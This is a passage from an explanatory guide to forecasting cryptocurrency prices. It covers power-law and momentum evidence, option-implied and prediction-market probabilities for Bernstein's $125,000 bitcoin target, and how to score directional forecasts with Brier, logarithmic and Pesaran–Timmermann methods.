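This is strong evidence against buying a forecasting tool because it uses a newer kind of neural network, but weaker evidence that hourly prices are unpredictable. Saidd trained the networks to minimize squared price errors, which favors forecasts close to "no change". The sign of a tiny predicted change may be almost random, even if the data contain some information about direction. The hit rate also scores each hourly step within the forecast, so it does not measure how often a network correctly predicted whether the price would be higher after 24 hours.

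Other coins' prices may also help predict a coin's returns. Baquero reports that Guo and co-authors (2024) used the past returns of some cryptocurrencies to predict those of others, and that a portfolio built on the forecasts made money after trading costs. This probably worked because news spreads slowly among thousands of coins that few people follow. The profit came from buying some coins and betting against others, which doesn't require knowing whether the market as a whole will rise.

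### One to six months

A one-day edge nearly disappears over a month. If a signal explains 2.7% of the variance in tomorrow's return and nothing about the following 29 days, it explains only 0.09% of the variance in the 30-day return, and the hit rate falls from 55% to 51%.

In a survey, Baquero found no peer-reviewed study in which a model reliably beat the naive forecast, which is today's price, at one to six months across different market periods. The only direct test, by Baquero and Tinoco (2026), had not yet passed peer review when the survey appeared. It used five separate test periods between 2016 and 2026 and 58 models, each of which could adjust today's price up or down or leave it unchanged. In every period, the training data favored leaving it unchanged, as the naive forecast does.

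This doesn't prove that monthly prices are unpredictable, because a modest edge could exist and go undetected. A 55% hit rate needs about 400 independent forecasts to be two standard errors above 50%. That is little more than a year of daily forecasts but 33 years of monthly ones, about twice as long as bitcoin has traded. Anyone who claims to have found a modest monthly edge in bitcoin's prices alone is therefore unlikely to have enough data to show it.

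### Power laws and stock-to-flow

The best case for a model comes from much longer horizons. Some analysts believe bitcoin's price follows a power law, P = c × t^β, where t is the number of days since the network started on January 3, 2009. On a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, a power law is a straight line with slope β. Baquero and Menezes fitted one to daily prices from August 2010 to March 2026 and found β ≈ 5.65, with an R² of 0.96. That R² measures how well the line fits past price levels, and it can't be converted into a hit rate. Almost any smooth upward curve fits a price that has risen from cents to tens of thousands of dollars.

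To test the power law out of sample, Baquero and Menezes fitted it to earlier prices only, for January 1 of each year from 2014 to 2024, and forecast the price up to 24 months ahead. The table gives their average errors as multiples, so 2.0 means the forecast was typically too high or too low by a factor of two. The "drift" column shows a random walk that keeps growing at its past average rate. The p-value comes from a Diebold–Mariano test comparing the power law with the naive forecast.

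| Months ahead | Naive | Power law | Drift | p-value, power law against naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.72 |
| 12 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 5.5 | 0.20 |
| 18 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| 24 | 4.7 | 2.2 | 14.5 | 0.08 |

The naive forecast is clearly more accurate at one and three months, because the power law does not use the current price. At 12 to 24 months, the power law has the smallest error, and it beat the drift forecast and three other standard statistical methods, each with a p-value below 0.05.

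Those four competing models were weak. They all extrapolate past growth, and bitcoin's early growth was too fast to last, so they also had larger errors than the naive forecast. The power law has slowing growth built in. Its error at 24 months is half that of the naive forecast, but luck could still explain its advantage.

The eleven tests are also not independent, because two-year forecasts made a year apart overlap by half. The whole test covers only six separate two-year periods. Hindsight may have improved the results too. Baquero's survey traces the explicit claim that price follows a power law in time to a Reddit post from September 2018. For the five test dates before that, the line used only earlier prices, but the people who chose a power law had seen later ones.

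The exponent depends on the date from which t is counted. If t begins 5,000 days before bitcoin existed, β rises from 5.65 to 16.49 and R² falls only to 0.91. A law of nature would not depend so heavily on an arbitrary choice. The forecast also changes. Over the year from December 2026, the line rises by 36% with the 2009 start and by 67% with the earlier one. Baquero and Menezes defend the 2009 start because it fits best, and they use the line as a forecasting tool without claiming that it reveals how bitcoin works.

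The power law may forecast well because it is simple. A ten-parameter curve made of three S-shaped waves fitted past prices much better than the power law did, but its forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 6.4 after two years. A ninth-degree polynomial also fitted the past closely, but its forecasts missed by an average of 6,773 powers of ten.

All these tests concern the price level, and Baquero and Menezes do not report how often the power law got the direction right. As a rough estimate, if the price starts exactly on the line in December 2026 and future errors follow a bell curve as wide as the past ones, the chance of a rise is about 61% over one year and 72% over two. The chance is higher if the price starts below the line and lower if it starts above. So even complete trust in the power law does not justify being 90% sure of a rise from the line over one or two years. The line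 also depends on bitcoin's network continuing to grow as it has, which many skeptics doubt.

Stock-to-flow, another popular formula, has done worse. It values bitcoin by its scarcity, measured as the number of existing coins divided by the number miners add each year. About 20 million coins exist and miners add some 164,000 a year, so the ratio is around 122. It roughly doubles each time the software halves the supply of new coins. The halving schedule has been public since bitcoin began, so traders have had years to include it in the price.

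Shelton (2024) found that stock-to-flow explained bitcoin's past returns but had "limited to no ability" to predict new ones. The ratio had an 81% correlation with the logarithm of time, and its apparent power disappeared once Shelton controlled for the period in which each return occurred. Any other variable that rose steadily over those years might have fitted about as well.

That finding is also a reason to doubt the power law, because Shelton tested the logarithm of time as a predictor of returns too. Its out-of-sample R² was −7%, which is worse than forecasting the average return. Shelton's forecasts were monthly, and the power law does worse than the naive forecast at that horizon anyway, so the two studies don't contradict each other. A mix of stock-to-flow with network, technical and sentiment signals did earn positive returns out of sample. No other study has yet confirmed that result,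 and a positive return is easy to earn on an asset that rose as much as bitcoin did.

### Momentum

Momentum, the tendency of recent winners to keep winning, is one of the best-known patterns in stock returns. *Cryptocurrency as an Investable Asset Class* also reports it among cryptocurrencies. Each week, the paper sorts coins into five groups by their return over the previous two weeks, then compares the groups' returns over the following week. The top group beat the bottom one by a statistically significant margin, both from 2014 to 2025 and since 2020.

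Sorting by the past 12 or 24 weeks in the same data produced no significant difference, so the two-week result could be the best of many backtests. But the review also cites Fieberg and co-authors (2024), who tried 20,736 ways of running such tests and found that momentum was one of the few patterns to hold up across them. This protects against overfitting much better than a single successful backtest does.

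Blockworks Research found the opposite pattern in a newer sample. After 2022, tokens with the highest returns over the previous three months went on to return 3.8 percentage points a month less than those with the lowest. The difference was 3.5 standard errors from zero, and the pattern also held when the firm sorted tokens by their returns over the past one or six months. In the 2020–21 boom, past returns had little relation to later ones.

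The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The review weights coins by market value, so large ones dominate its results, while the reversal Blockworks Research found came mostly from smaller tokens. Among tokens worth more than $100 million, the gap shrank to 1.1 points a month and was no longer significant. Prices might also keep moving in the same direction for a week or two and then reverse over several months. Still, a forecaster who relied on three-month momentum in small tokens after 2022 would have bet the wrong way, and nobody knows whether the new pattern will last longer than the old one.

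Both studies rank coins against each other rather than predicting whether one will rise. In the Blockworks Research sample, recent losers lost 50% in total and recent winners lost 87%. The signal is also small compared with the volatility of a single token. If tokens with 100% volatility have a flat expected price on average, a gap of 3.8 points a month means a recent winner has about a 42% chance of rising over the next month and a recent loser about 47%.

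## Probabilities for price targets from volatility, options and prediction markets

Volatility limits how likely a price is to reach a distant target, even when no signal predicts the price's direction. A forecaster can use simple arithmetic to turn a target and a deadline into a probability, then compare it with the prices of options and prediction-market contracts.

### From a target to a probability

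In late August 2026, Bernstein analysts led by Gautam Chhugani set a year-end target of $125,000 for bitcoin. Bitcoin traded at $86,093 on October 5, so it needed to rise 45% in 87 days to reach the target (Daodu, 2026, *Bernstein Says $125,000 by December*).

As a log return, that rise is ln(125,000/86,093) = 0.373. If volatility is 50% a year, the standard deviation over 87 days is 50% × √(87/365) = 0.244. If the expected gain is zero, the average log return is −σ²/2 a year, or −0.030 over the period. The target is (0.373 + 0.030)/0.244 = 1.65 standard deviations above that average, and about 5% of a bell curve lies beyond that point.

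In general,

P(close above K) = Φ((m − ln(K/S)) / s)

where S is today's price, K is the target, m is the average log return over the whole period and s is σ√T. If K equals S, this is the formula for the chance of a rise.

Subtracting two such probabilities gives the chance of finishing within a range. On November 14, with bitcoin at $65,906, Daodu put the most probable year-end close between $65,000 and $73,000. Assuming bitcoin's long-run volatility of about 62% and no expected gain, the chance of a close in that range was about 20%. The "most probable" range was therefore still unlikely, with a close outside it about four times as likely as one inside.

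### Closing above a target and touching it

Daodu describes $125,000 as a price that bitcoin could "hit" by December 31, so the target would count as reached even if the price fell back the next day. This condition is much easier to meet than finishing the year above $125,000.

Suppose the average log return is zero. Once the price reaches the target, further rises and falls are equally likely, so half of the paths that touch the target before the deadline finish above it and half below. Every path that finishes above the target must first cross it, so touching the target is twice as likely as finishing above it. Mathematicians call this the reflection principle, because each path that finishes above the target has a mirror image that touches it but finishes below. In the earlier example, bitcoin had about a 20% chance of ending the year above $80,000, so its chance of touching $80,000 was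 about 40%.

The ratio is a little more than two if the average log return is negative and less than two if it is positive. When the expected gain is zero, the exact formula is

P(touch K) = Φ(−b/s − s/2) + (S/K) × Φ(−b/s + s/2)

where b is ln(K/S). For Bernstein's target this gives 5.0% + 0.69 × 8.0% = 10.5%.

The formula assumes that the price is monitored continuously. If only daily closing prices count, the chance falls to about 9%. The choice of price source also matters more for touching a target than for closing above it, because a few seconds of faulty prices on one exchange, such as Binance.US's brief $138,000 bitcoin price, could count as a touch.

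### How Bernstein's target fared

The 50% volatility is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. The table repeats the calculation for October 5 with other volatilities, still assuming no expected gain.

| Volatility | Chance of closing above $125,000 | Chance of touching $125,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2% | 5% |
| 50% | 5% | 10% |
| 62% | 8% | 18% |
| 86% | 14% | 31% |

Higher volatility raises the chance of closing above a high price target only up to a point. It makes large rises more likely, but it also lowers the median price if the expected price stays the same. Under the bell curve, the chance of closing above $125,000 never exceeds 19%, however high the volatility. For that chance to reach 50% at 50% volatility, a forecaster would have to expect a gain of about 50% in less than three months.

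Daodu reports that bitcoin gained at least 45% in seven of the past 13 fourth quarters, a base rate of 54%. Seven such gains would be almost impossible if the chance had been 5% each time, so the assumptions behind the 5% estimate clearly did not fit bitcoin's past. Its price grew very fast in those years and was more volatile in the early ones. But its log return averaged 43% a year from the end of 2013 to September 2025, and even if that continued, the chance of gaining at least 45% in a quarter would be only 19% at 62% volatility. The 54% may also be high partly because people single out the fourth quarter after seeing how well it did.

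The chance of reaching a target shrinks as the deadline approaches, even if the price hardly moves. At 62% volatility, the chance of bitcoin touching $125,000 was 18% on October 5. By October 21 the price had fallen only 2%, to $84,082, but the chance had dropped to 12%. On November 14 the chance was about 0.3%.

Early on December 5, bitcoin was below $41,000, about half its level of November 4, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026). Bitcoin would have to triple in 26 days to reach Bernstein's target. The chance of that is less than one in a thousand, even at 118% volatility.

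The fall also suggests that 50% volatility was too low. With a bell curve, the chance of a drop to $41,000 or lower by December 5 is about one in 5,000 at 50% volatility and one in 400 at 62%. Fat tails also raise the chance, to about one in 230 for a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom at 50% volatility. But that distribution lowers the chance of closing above Bernstein's target of $125,000 from 5% to about 3%, because it has more very small and very large moves than a bell curve and fewer at 1.65 standard deviations.

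### What options add

A forecaster doesn't have to guess the volatility if the asset has an active options market. A call option gives its holder the right to buy at a fixed price, the strike, on a set date. A call on bitcoin with a strike of $125,000 pays $5,000 if bitcoin ends at $130,000, and nothing if it ends below $125,000. A put option gives the right to sell, so it pays when the price ends below the strike.

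The Black–Scholes formula calculates an option's price from the asset's price, the strike, the time left, the interest rate and the volatility σ. Traders can look up everything except σ, so they solve for the value that makes the formula match the option's market price, called the implied volatility. On October 5, ignoring interest, a call expiring on December 31 with a strike equal to bitcoin's price would have been worth about $8,400 at 50% volatility and $10,400 at 62%. If it traded at $10,400, its implied volatility was 62%, and the third row of the table applies.

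Implied volatility can reflect upcoming events, such as a central bank meeting, that past prices can't. It can also change quickly. On December 6, EconoTimes' *Deribit Christmas Bitcoin Options Show a 32-Point Downside Volatility Premium* (2026) reported an unverified snapshot of data from the options exchange Deribit for options expiring on December 25. Puts with strikes about 20% below bitcoin's price had an implied volatility of 118%, and comparable calls had 86%. Both figures are far above bitcoin's long-run volatility of 62%.

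A single bell curve can't have two volatilities, so these prices imply a different distribution. In *Prices of State-Contingent Claims Implicit in Option Prices* (1978), Douglas Breeden and Robert Litzenberger showed how to recover it. Suppose that on October 5 a call with a strike of $120,000 cost $990 and one with a strike of $130,000 cost $485. A trader who buys the first and sells the second pays $505. The pair pays $10,000 if bitcoin finishes above $130,000, nothing if it finishes below $120,000, and an amount in between otherwise. This is close to a bet that pays $10,000 if bitcoin finishes above $125,000, so its price implies a probability of about 505/10,000, or 5%.

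Repeating this for every pair of neighboring strikes gives the probability of finishing above each level, and the differences between those probabilities give the whole distribution. If C is the price of a call with strike K, and r is the interest rate, then

P(close above K) = −e^(rT) × ∂C/∂K

The derivative ∂C/∂K is the change in the call's price for each dollar added to the strike. The forecaster has to estimate call prices between the listed strikes. Few options trade at strikes far from the current price, so the estimates there are rough.

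For the December figures, Breeden and Litzenberger's method gives about a 20% chance of a fall of at least 20% by Christmas and about the same chance of a rise that large, if implied volatility declines evenly from the low strike to the high one. Putting each implied volatility into the bell-curve formula separately gives 24% for the fall and 15% for the rise, because the formula ignores how volatility changes between strikes. That gap could be misread as a sign that traders expected a further crash. The puts still cost more than the calls, because the falls they insure against would be deeper on average than the matching rises.

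### Why option prices do not give the real chance

Probabilities taken from option prices are risk-neutral, which means they include a risk premium. Suppose everybody agrees that bitcoin has a 10% chance of crashing. People who own a lot of it might pay 13 cents for a contract that pays $1 after a crash, because that is when they would need the money most. The risk-neutral probability of a crash would then be 13%, higher than the 10% everybody believes.

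The charge for risk tends to make option prices understate the chance of a rise. In the risk-neutral distribution, bitcoin's expected price grows only at the interest rate, but few people would hold such a volatile asset without expecting more. At the reward for risk in Merton's stock data, an asset with 50% volatility would return about 20% a year above cash. That extra return raises the chance of closing above $125,000 from 5% to about 7%, and the chance of touching it from 10% to 14%.

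Option sellers also usually charge for more volatility than later occurs, which makes large moves in both directions look too likely. For a target above the current price, the two effects partly cancel. For a crash, both raise the risk-neutral probability above the real chance.

### What prediction markets add

Prediction markets give a probability more directly. On Kalshi or Polymarket, a "Yes" contract pays $1 if bitcoin meets the stated condition and nothing otherwise, so a price of 10 cents suggests a 10% chance.

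A contract's price should be compared with a formula for the same payout condition. *Public Opinion as an Option* (2026) compares minute-by-minute prices of Kalshi's bitcoin contracts with probabilities from a version of the Black–Scholes model. The contracts pay if bitcoin touches the target, but until that happens, the paper uses the chance of finishing above it. By the reflection principle, a correct contract price should be about twice that figure. If the model gives 5%, traders who pay 10 cents for the contract may look too optimistic even though the price is correct.

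*Do Prediction Markets Match Option Prices?* (Portnaya, 2026) matched the asset, target and deadline more closely. It compared Polymarket's hourly price for a September 2023 bitcoin contract with the value of the same bet implied by a call option on Binance. Over 214 hours, Polymarket's price was 5.6 percentage points higher on average. With Deribit's options and three bitcoin contracts, the average gap was 11 points. A charge for risk can't easily explain these gaps, because it should affect two prices for the same payoff about equally. However, the sample is small, and hourly prices of one contract are far from independent.

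The gap was widest for unlikely events and distant deadlines, which Portnaya attributes to speculative demand. Economists have long known of a similar pattern in horse racing, the favorite–longshot bias, in which bettors pay too much for outsiders and too little for favorites. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) cites a study by Ali that found this bias across more than 20,000 races. Constantin Bürgi, Wanying Deng and Karl Whelan also found it on Kalshi in *Makers and Takers* (2025). Prices there became more accurate as contracts approached their end, but people who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money on average. At that rate, an 8-cent contract would win about 3% of the time.

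Betting against an overpriced long shot earns traders too little for them to correct the price fully. Suppose a contract costs 8 cents and its true chance of paying $1 is 5%. Betting against it costs 92 cents and earns an average of 3 cents. A fee might take 1 cent, and the 92 cents could have earned almost 1 cent in a savings account over three months. That leaves an expected profit of about 1 cent for risking 92 cents.

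Thin trading adds uncertainty. If the highest offer to buy is 6 cents and the lowest offer to sell is 12, a last trade at 12 cents may reflect one impatient buyer. The midpoint of 9 cents gives a better estimate of the probability, but anything from 6% to 12% is consistent with these offers.

The economist Charles Manski showed that a price can also differ from traders' average belief. In his model, traders have equal budgets and spend everything on whichever side they think is underpriced. At a price of 20 cents, a dollar buys five Yes contracts or 1.25 No contracts, so the numbers of Yes and No contracts match when a fifth of the money is on Yes. The price therefore implies only that a fifth of the traders think the chance is above 20%. The average belief across all traders could be anywhere from 4% to 36%.

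Supporters of prediction markets often cite elections, where a study by Berg et al., cited in the weather paper, found that markets outperformed polls over long horizons. But the weather paper also notes that good overall accuracy doesn't guarantee accurate prices for very likely or very unlikely events. The year-end price targets that make headlines are mostly unlikely events.

### When to depart from market prices

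The market's probability is a sensible default because traders can profit from correcting a wrong price. A forecaster who departs from it should be able to explain what traders have missed or why the price misstates what they believe.

Departures from the market's probability are easiest to defend when they correct for a known problem. If the contract pays when the asset touches the target and the question is about the closing price, the forecaster can roughly halve the contract's price. A long shot trading at 8 cents should get a probability below 8%, especially when options imply less. If important news arrived after the last trade, the contract's price is out of date. A forecaster may also know something that few traders do, though this is more plausible for a small token than for bitcoin. Bernstein's case for $125,000 rested partly on bitcoin's four-year cycle, which traders had known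 about for years.

A forecast that differs from the volatility-based probability is easier to judge when the difference is converted into an expected return. The example forecast of November 14 gave bitcoin a 35% chance of finishing the year above $80,000, against 20% from volatility alone. At 62% volatility, a 35% chance requires an expected gain of about 14% in 47 days, or more than 170% a year. A forecaster who has reasons for 35% but finds that return hard to believe can take a weighted average of the two probabilities. Giving 80% of the weight to the volatility figure and 20% to their own produces 23%.

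### Tokens without options or a prediction market

Most new tokens have no options or prediction-market contracts, so the forecaster has to estimate volatility from a few months of past prices. If the token's daily moves have been twice as large as bitcoin's, the forecaster can also double the volatility implied by bitcoin's options, which reflects recent news.

Suppose a token's annualized volatility is 120% and its expected return is zero. It has about a 7% chance of ending three months at more than double its current price, and about a 17% chance of reaching double at some point during that time.

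Base rates provide a check on these probabilities. In Jump Crypto's sample, 71% of new tokens had lost value against bitcoin after a quarter, and the median return was −43%. If log returns follow a bell curve, their average is ln(0.57) = −0.56. Since 71% of the curve lies below zero, zero is 0.55 standard deviations above the average, which makes the standard deviation 1.02. The chance of doubling against bitcoin in a quarter is then about 11%. The same calculation with the one-year figures, a median of −78% and 84% of tokens down, gives about a 7% chance of doubling in a year.

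The two methods measure slightly different things. The first uses one token's volatility and a price in dollars, while the base rate also reflects differences between tokens and measures them against bitcoin. About 10% would be a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that a token closes at double its price after three months. The chance that it touches that price at some point during the three months is probably more than twice as high, because many tokens rise briefly before they fall. For a token that hardly trades, one small purchase could push the quoted price to the target, so the question should require a minimum trading volume at that price.

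## Scoring forecasts against a coin flip and a base rate

The simplest way to score forecasts once their deadlines have passed is the hit rate, the share of up-or-down calls that were right, but it ignores how confident the forecaster was. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, give the example of an event with a 60% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 60% and one who says 100% both expect the event, so they have the same hit rate, although only the first has the right probability.

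### Two scores that reward honesty

The Brier score takes confidence into account. The score for one forecast is (p − x)², where p is the stated probability of a rise and x is 1 if the price rises and 0 otherwise. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the price rises and 0.49 if it falls. The forecaster's overall score is the average over all forecasts, and lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. In Yang and colleagues' example, the 60% forecast has an expected score of 0.24 and the 100% forecast has an expected score of 0.40.

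Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the score for rain forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He added up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are twice as large as modern ones. A coin flip scores 0.5 in his version and 0.25 in the modern one.

If the true chance of a rise is q, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

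as Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) show in *Foresight Arena*. The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q. Anyone who wants the best expected score therefore has to state the probability they believe. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

Some reasonable-looking scores don't reward honest forecasts. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, point out that scoring by the unsquared gap between forecast and outcome rewards exaggeration. If the true chance is 55%, a forecaster who says 55% expects an average gap of 0.495, while one who says 100% expects a smaller and therefore better gap of 0.45.

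The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so a 70% forecast of a rise scores 0.36 after a rise and 1.20 after a fall. A coin-flip forecast of 50% always scores 0.69. If the true probability of a rise is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p, −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero only at p = q, where the expected score is lowest.

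The two scores differ most for very unlikely events. Suppose a token has a 1% chance of rising tenfold and a forecaster says 0.1%. This mistake makes the expected Brier score less than 1% worse but the expected logarithmic score 25% worse. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, recalls that this happened to some players after his mathematics department adopted the logarithmic score for its football prediction tournaments.

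A prize for first place can undo the incentive to forecast honestly. Players just behind the leader can improve their chance of winning by exaggerating their forecasts. The leader is tempted to be too cautious, and MacKay admits he protected his own lead in 2010 by making his last few forecasts more cautious than he believed they should be.

### What overconfidence costs

Suppose a coin's price has a 55% chance of rising each day. The table gives the expected scores of forecasters who each state a different fixed probability every day.

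| Stated chance of a rise | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.693 | 50.0% |
| 55% | 0.2475 | 0.688 | 50.3% |
| 60% | 0.2500 | 0.693 | 50.0% |
| 70% | 0.2700 | 0.738 | 48.0% |
| 90% | 0.3700 | 1.094 | 39.2% |

The honest forecaster gains 0.0025 over the coin flip, while the one who says 90% loses 0.12. A single 90% forecast would be expected to cancel the gains from 48 honest ones. On the logarithmic score, the loss is 80 times the gain.

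If the true chance of a rise is 55%, a 60% forecast scores no better on average than a coin flip. The expected Brier score increases with the squared distance between the forecast and the true chance, and 60% and 50% are equally far from 55%. In general, a forecast beats the coin flip on average only if the true chance is closer to the forecast than to 50%. A 90% forecast does so only if the true chance is above 70%, which is far more than any reliable signal for daily bitcoin prices has offered.

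The last column shows the Brier Index, which Kučinskas and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute devised because few people can interpret squared probabilities. It is (1 − √Brier score) × 100%, so perfect foresight scores 100%, a constant forecast of 50% scores 50%, and complete certainty in the wrong outcome every time scores 0%. The index is not the percentage of correct calls, since someone who said 51% before every rise and 49% before every fall would get every direction right but score only 51%.

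Kučinskas and colleagues first described the index as strictly proper, then withdrew the claim in March 2026 after readers objected. For a single forecast, the index depends on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, so it rewards exaggeration. The distortion is already small with ten independent forecasts, but the Brier score is the safer choice for a short record.

### Skill in a rising market

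A skill score expresses the improvement over a benchmark as a proportion:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / benchmark's Brier score)

A perfect forecaster scores 1, or 100%. A score of zero is no better than the benchmark, and a negative score is worse. In the 55% example, the honest forecaster scores 1% against the coin flip and the 90% forecaster scores −48%.

The choice of benchmark matters most when prices usually rise. The American stock market, for example, has risen in about 73% of years since 1928. Suppose a forecaster had predicted a rise every year with 80% confidence.

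| Forecast every year | Brier score | Skill against 50% | Skill against the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0% | −28% |
| 73% (the base rate) | 0.195 | 22% | 0% |
| 80% | 0.199 | 20% | −2% |
| 100% | 0.265 | −6% | −36% |

The 80% forecaster beats the coin flip by a wide margin despite giving the same forecast every year, but shows no skill when compared with the base rate. A forecaster who said "up" with complete certainty every year would score worse than both benchmarks, despite being right almost three times out of four.

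This comparison is slightly unfair, because nobody knew in 1928 that 73% of the following years would bring a rise. A fairer benchmark uses the rate known at the time of each forecast, as Brier recommended for weather. Forecasters then also get some credit for recognizing an unusual period. In Brier's example, it rained on three of ten occasions. Always forecasting 30% scored 0.42 on his scale, slightly better than the 0.44 from forecasting an assumed long-run rate of 20%. A price forecaster could earn similar credit by expecting a boom, though one correct guess about a single boom may be luck.

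A base-rate benchmark also prevents a forecaster from looking skilled by choosing easy questions. If someone gives each of 100 tokens a 1% chance of rising tenfold in a month, and one does, their Brier score is 0.0099. That is far better than the coin flip's 0.25, but anybody who knew the base rate would have scored the same. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments with different events. The choice of benchmark also matters for less extreme questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025), the best AI model tested beat the coin flip by about 9% but the 40% base rate by only 5.7%.

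Dividing a forecaster's score by the coin flip's fixed score of 0.25 preserves the incentive to be honest. That incentive can weaken if the divisor is instead calculated from the outcomes, although Gneiting and Raftery (2005) note in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that this effect becomes negligible over many independent forecasts.

### How many forecasts a verdict needs

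Someone who guesses at random gets at least 55 calls out of 100 right about 18% of the time, so 100 calls can't establish a 55% hit rate. The number needed depends on how often the test may err. A common standard is a two-sided 5% test with 80% power. Such a test wrongly rejects chance for 5% of people who are guessing, and it detects 80% of forecasters who have the stated skill. If h is the true hit rate, the number of independent calls is

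n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(h(1 − h))) / (h − 0.5))²

For a hit rate of 55%, this comes to about 780 calls, and for 60% about 195.

Suppose a forecaster always gives a 55% probability and is right 55% of the time. Each correct forecast has a Brier score 0.0475 better than a coin flip's, and each wrong one has a score 0.0525 worse. The average gain is 0.0025, but the standard deviation across forecasts is about 0.05, or 20 times as large. It therefore takes about 1,600 forecasts for the average gain to reach two standard errors.

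This figure is higher because a 55% forecast loses more when it is wrong than it gains when it is right. Such forecasts must therefore be right more than 52.5% of the time, the midpoint between 50% and 55%, to beat the coin flip. A true hit rate of 55% is five points above the 50% expected from guessing but only 2.5 points above this threshold, and halving the margin quadruples the number of forecasts needed.

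The figures of 780 and 1,600 forecasts are also based on different levels of power, because 1,600 forecasts give only about a 50% chance of reaching two standard errors. The table shows both tests at both power levels.

| True chance of being right | Hit rate, 50% power | Hit rate, 80% power | Brier score, 50% power | Brier score, 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 2,500 | 4,900 | 10,000 | 19,600 |
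| 55% | 400 | 780 | 1,600 | 3,100 |
| 60% | 100 | 195 | 380 | 750 |
| 70% | 25 | 47 | 84 | 165 |

The hit rate is the quicker way to find out whether a forecaster knows anything about direction, but it doesn't measure how good their probabilities are. A forecaster with a real 55% hit rate who always says 90% would pass the hit-rate test but do much worse than a coin flip on the Brier score.

Comparing two forecasters also takes many questions. In MacKay's example, one forecaster knows the true probabilities, which are all 50%, and the other is always ten percentage points off. The worse forecaster still has a 16% chance of getting the better score after 100 questions and a 2% chance after 400. As a rule of thumb, if two people's forecasts typically differ by ten points, their average Brier scores over 100 independent questions need to differ by more than 0.02 before luck becomes an unlikely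 explanation.

The benchmark can also be a market price. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that a forecaster who typically differs from the market's probability by 15 points needs about 350 forecasts to establish an advantage of 0.02, and four times as many for 0.01. They use a one-sided test, which needs somewhat fewer forecasts than a two-sided one. A forecaster who copies the market always gets the same score as the market, so their scores can't show whether they have any skill, however many forecasts they make.

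### Twenty coins on one day

All these numbers hold only if the forecasts are independent. Independence may be a reasonable assumption for a mixture of elections, football matches and film awards, but it is badly wrong for cryptocurrencies, which tend to rise and fall together.

Suppose a forecaster says on Monday that 20 coins will rise by Tuesday, and 15 of them do. If each coin had an independent 50% chance of rising, at least 15 would rise by chance about 2% of the time. Now suppose each coin still has a 50% chance, but the returns of any two have a correlation of 0.6, which is not an extreme assumption for coins that follow bitcoin. If returns follow a bell curve, at least 15 coins would then rise about 32% of the time, because a good day for the market lifts most of them at once.

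A correlation of 0.6 between returns corresponds to about 0.41 between up-or-down outcomes. Putting that into the formula for the equivalent number of independent cases gives

20 / (1 + 19 × 0.41) ≈ 2.3

The twenty calls provide little more evidence than two independent calls. A forecaster who made twenty such calls every day would have 780 after 39 days, but only as much evidence as about 90 independent calls. Gathering as much evidence as 780 independent calls would take almost a year.

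The problem is much smaller if the forecaster expects ten of the coins to rise and the other ten to fall. A market-wide rise then makes about as many calls wrong as right, so a high hit rate is better evidence that the forecaster can tell the coins apart. It is still little evidence of whether they can predict the market as a whole.

A simple remedy is to average the scores of all forecasts made on the same day and count each day as one observation. This doesn't help if the forecasts cover overlapping periods. Those forecasts need a correction like the one in the Diebold–Mariano test.

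### Separating skill from a habit of saying "up"

The usual hit-rate test compares a forecaster with a 50% benchmark, which is too easy to beat for someone who mostly predicts rises in a rising market. Pesaran and Timmermann proposed a test that corrects for this in *A Simple Nonparametric Test of Predictive Performance* (1992) and first applied it to British manufacturers' expectations about prices.

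Suppose an asset rose in 60 of 100 months. A forecaster said "up" in 80 months and "down" in 20, and was right 62 times. If the calls had nothing to do with the outcomes, 80% × 60% = 48% of months would be correct "up" calls and 20% × 40% = 8% would be correct "down" calls, for a hit rate of 56%. Only the other six percentage points could reflect skill.

The test divides that difference by its standard error. In the version given by statsmodels, a statistics library for the programming language Python, the formula is

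S = (h − e) / √(v − w)

Here h is the observed hit rate and e is the rate expected without skill. If a is the share of months with a rise, b is the share of "up" calls and n is the number of months, then

e = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

v = e(1 − e) / n

w = [(2a − 1)² b(1 − b) + (2b − 1)² a(1 − a)] / n

The formula includes w because e is estimated from the same data. For this forecaster, the standard error is 0.039 and S is 0.06/0.039, or about 1.5, which luck could easily explain. In a test against 50%, the same record would have been 2.4 standard errors above chance, enough to conclude that the forecaster was skilled.

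If a forecaster says "up" every month, the observed and expected hit rates are identical and the standard error is zero. The formula gives 0/0, so the test can't detect skill, however often the price rose. The forecaster may have been right to expect rises, but a record with no "down" calls contains no evidence that they could predict a fall.

Like the simpler tests, this one assumes independent observations. In *Testing the value of directional forecasts in the presence of serial correlation*, Blaskowitz and Herwartz (2014) found in simulations that the test detects skill too often when successive observations are correlated. Overlapping forecasts therefore need a corrected test, such as the version for dependent data that Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) proposed in *Testing Dependence Among Serially Correlated Multi-Category Variables*.

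### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

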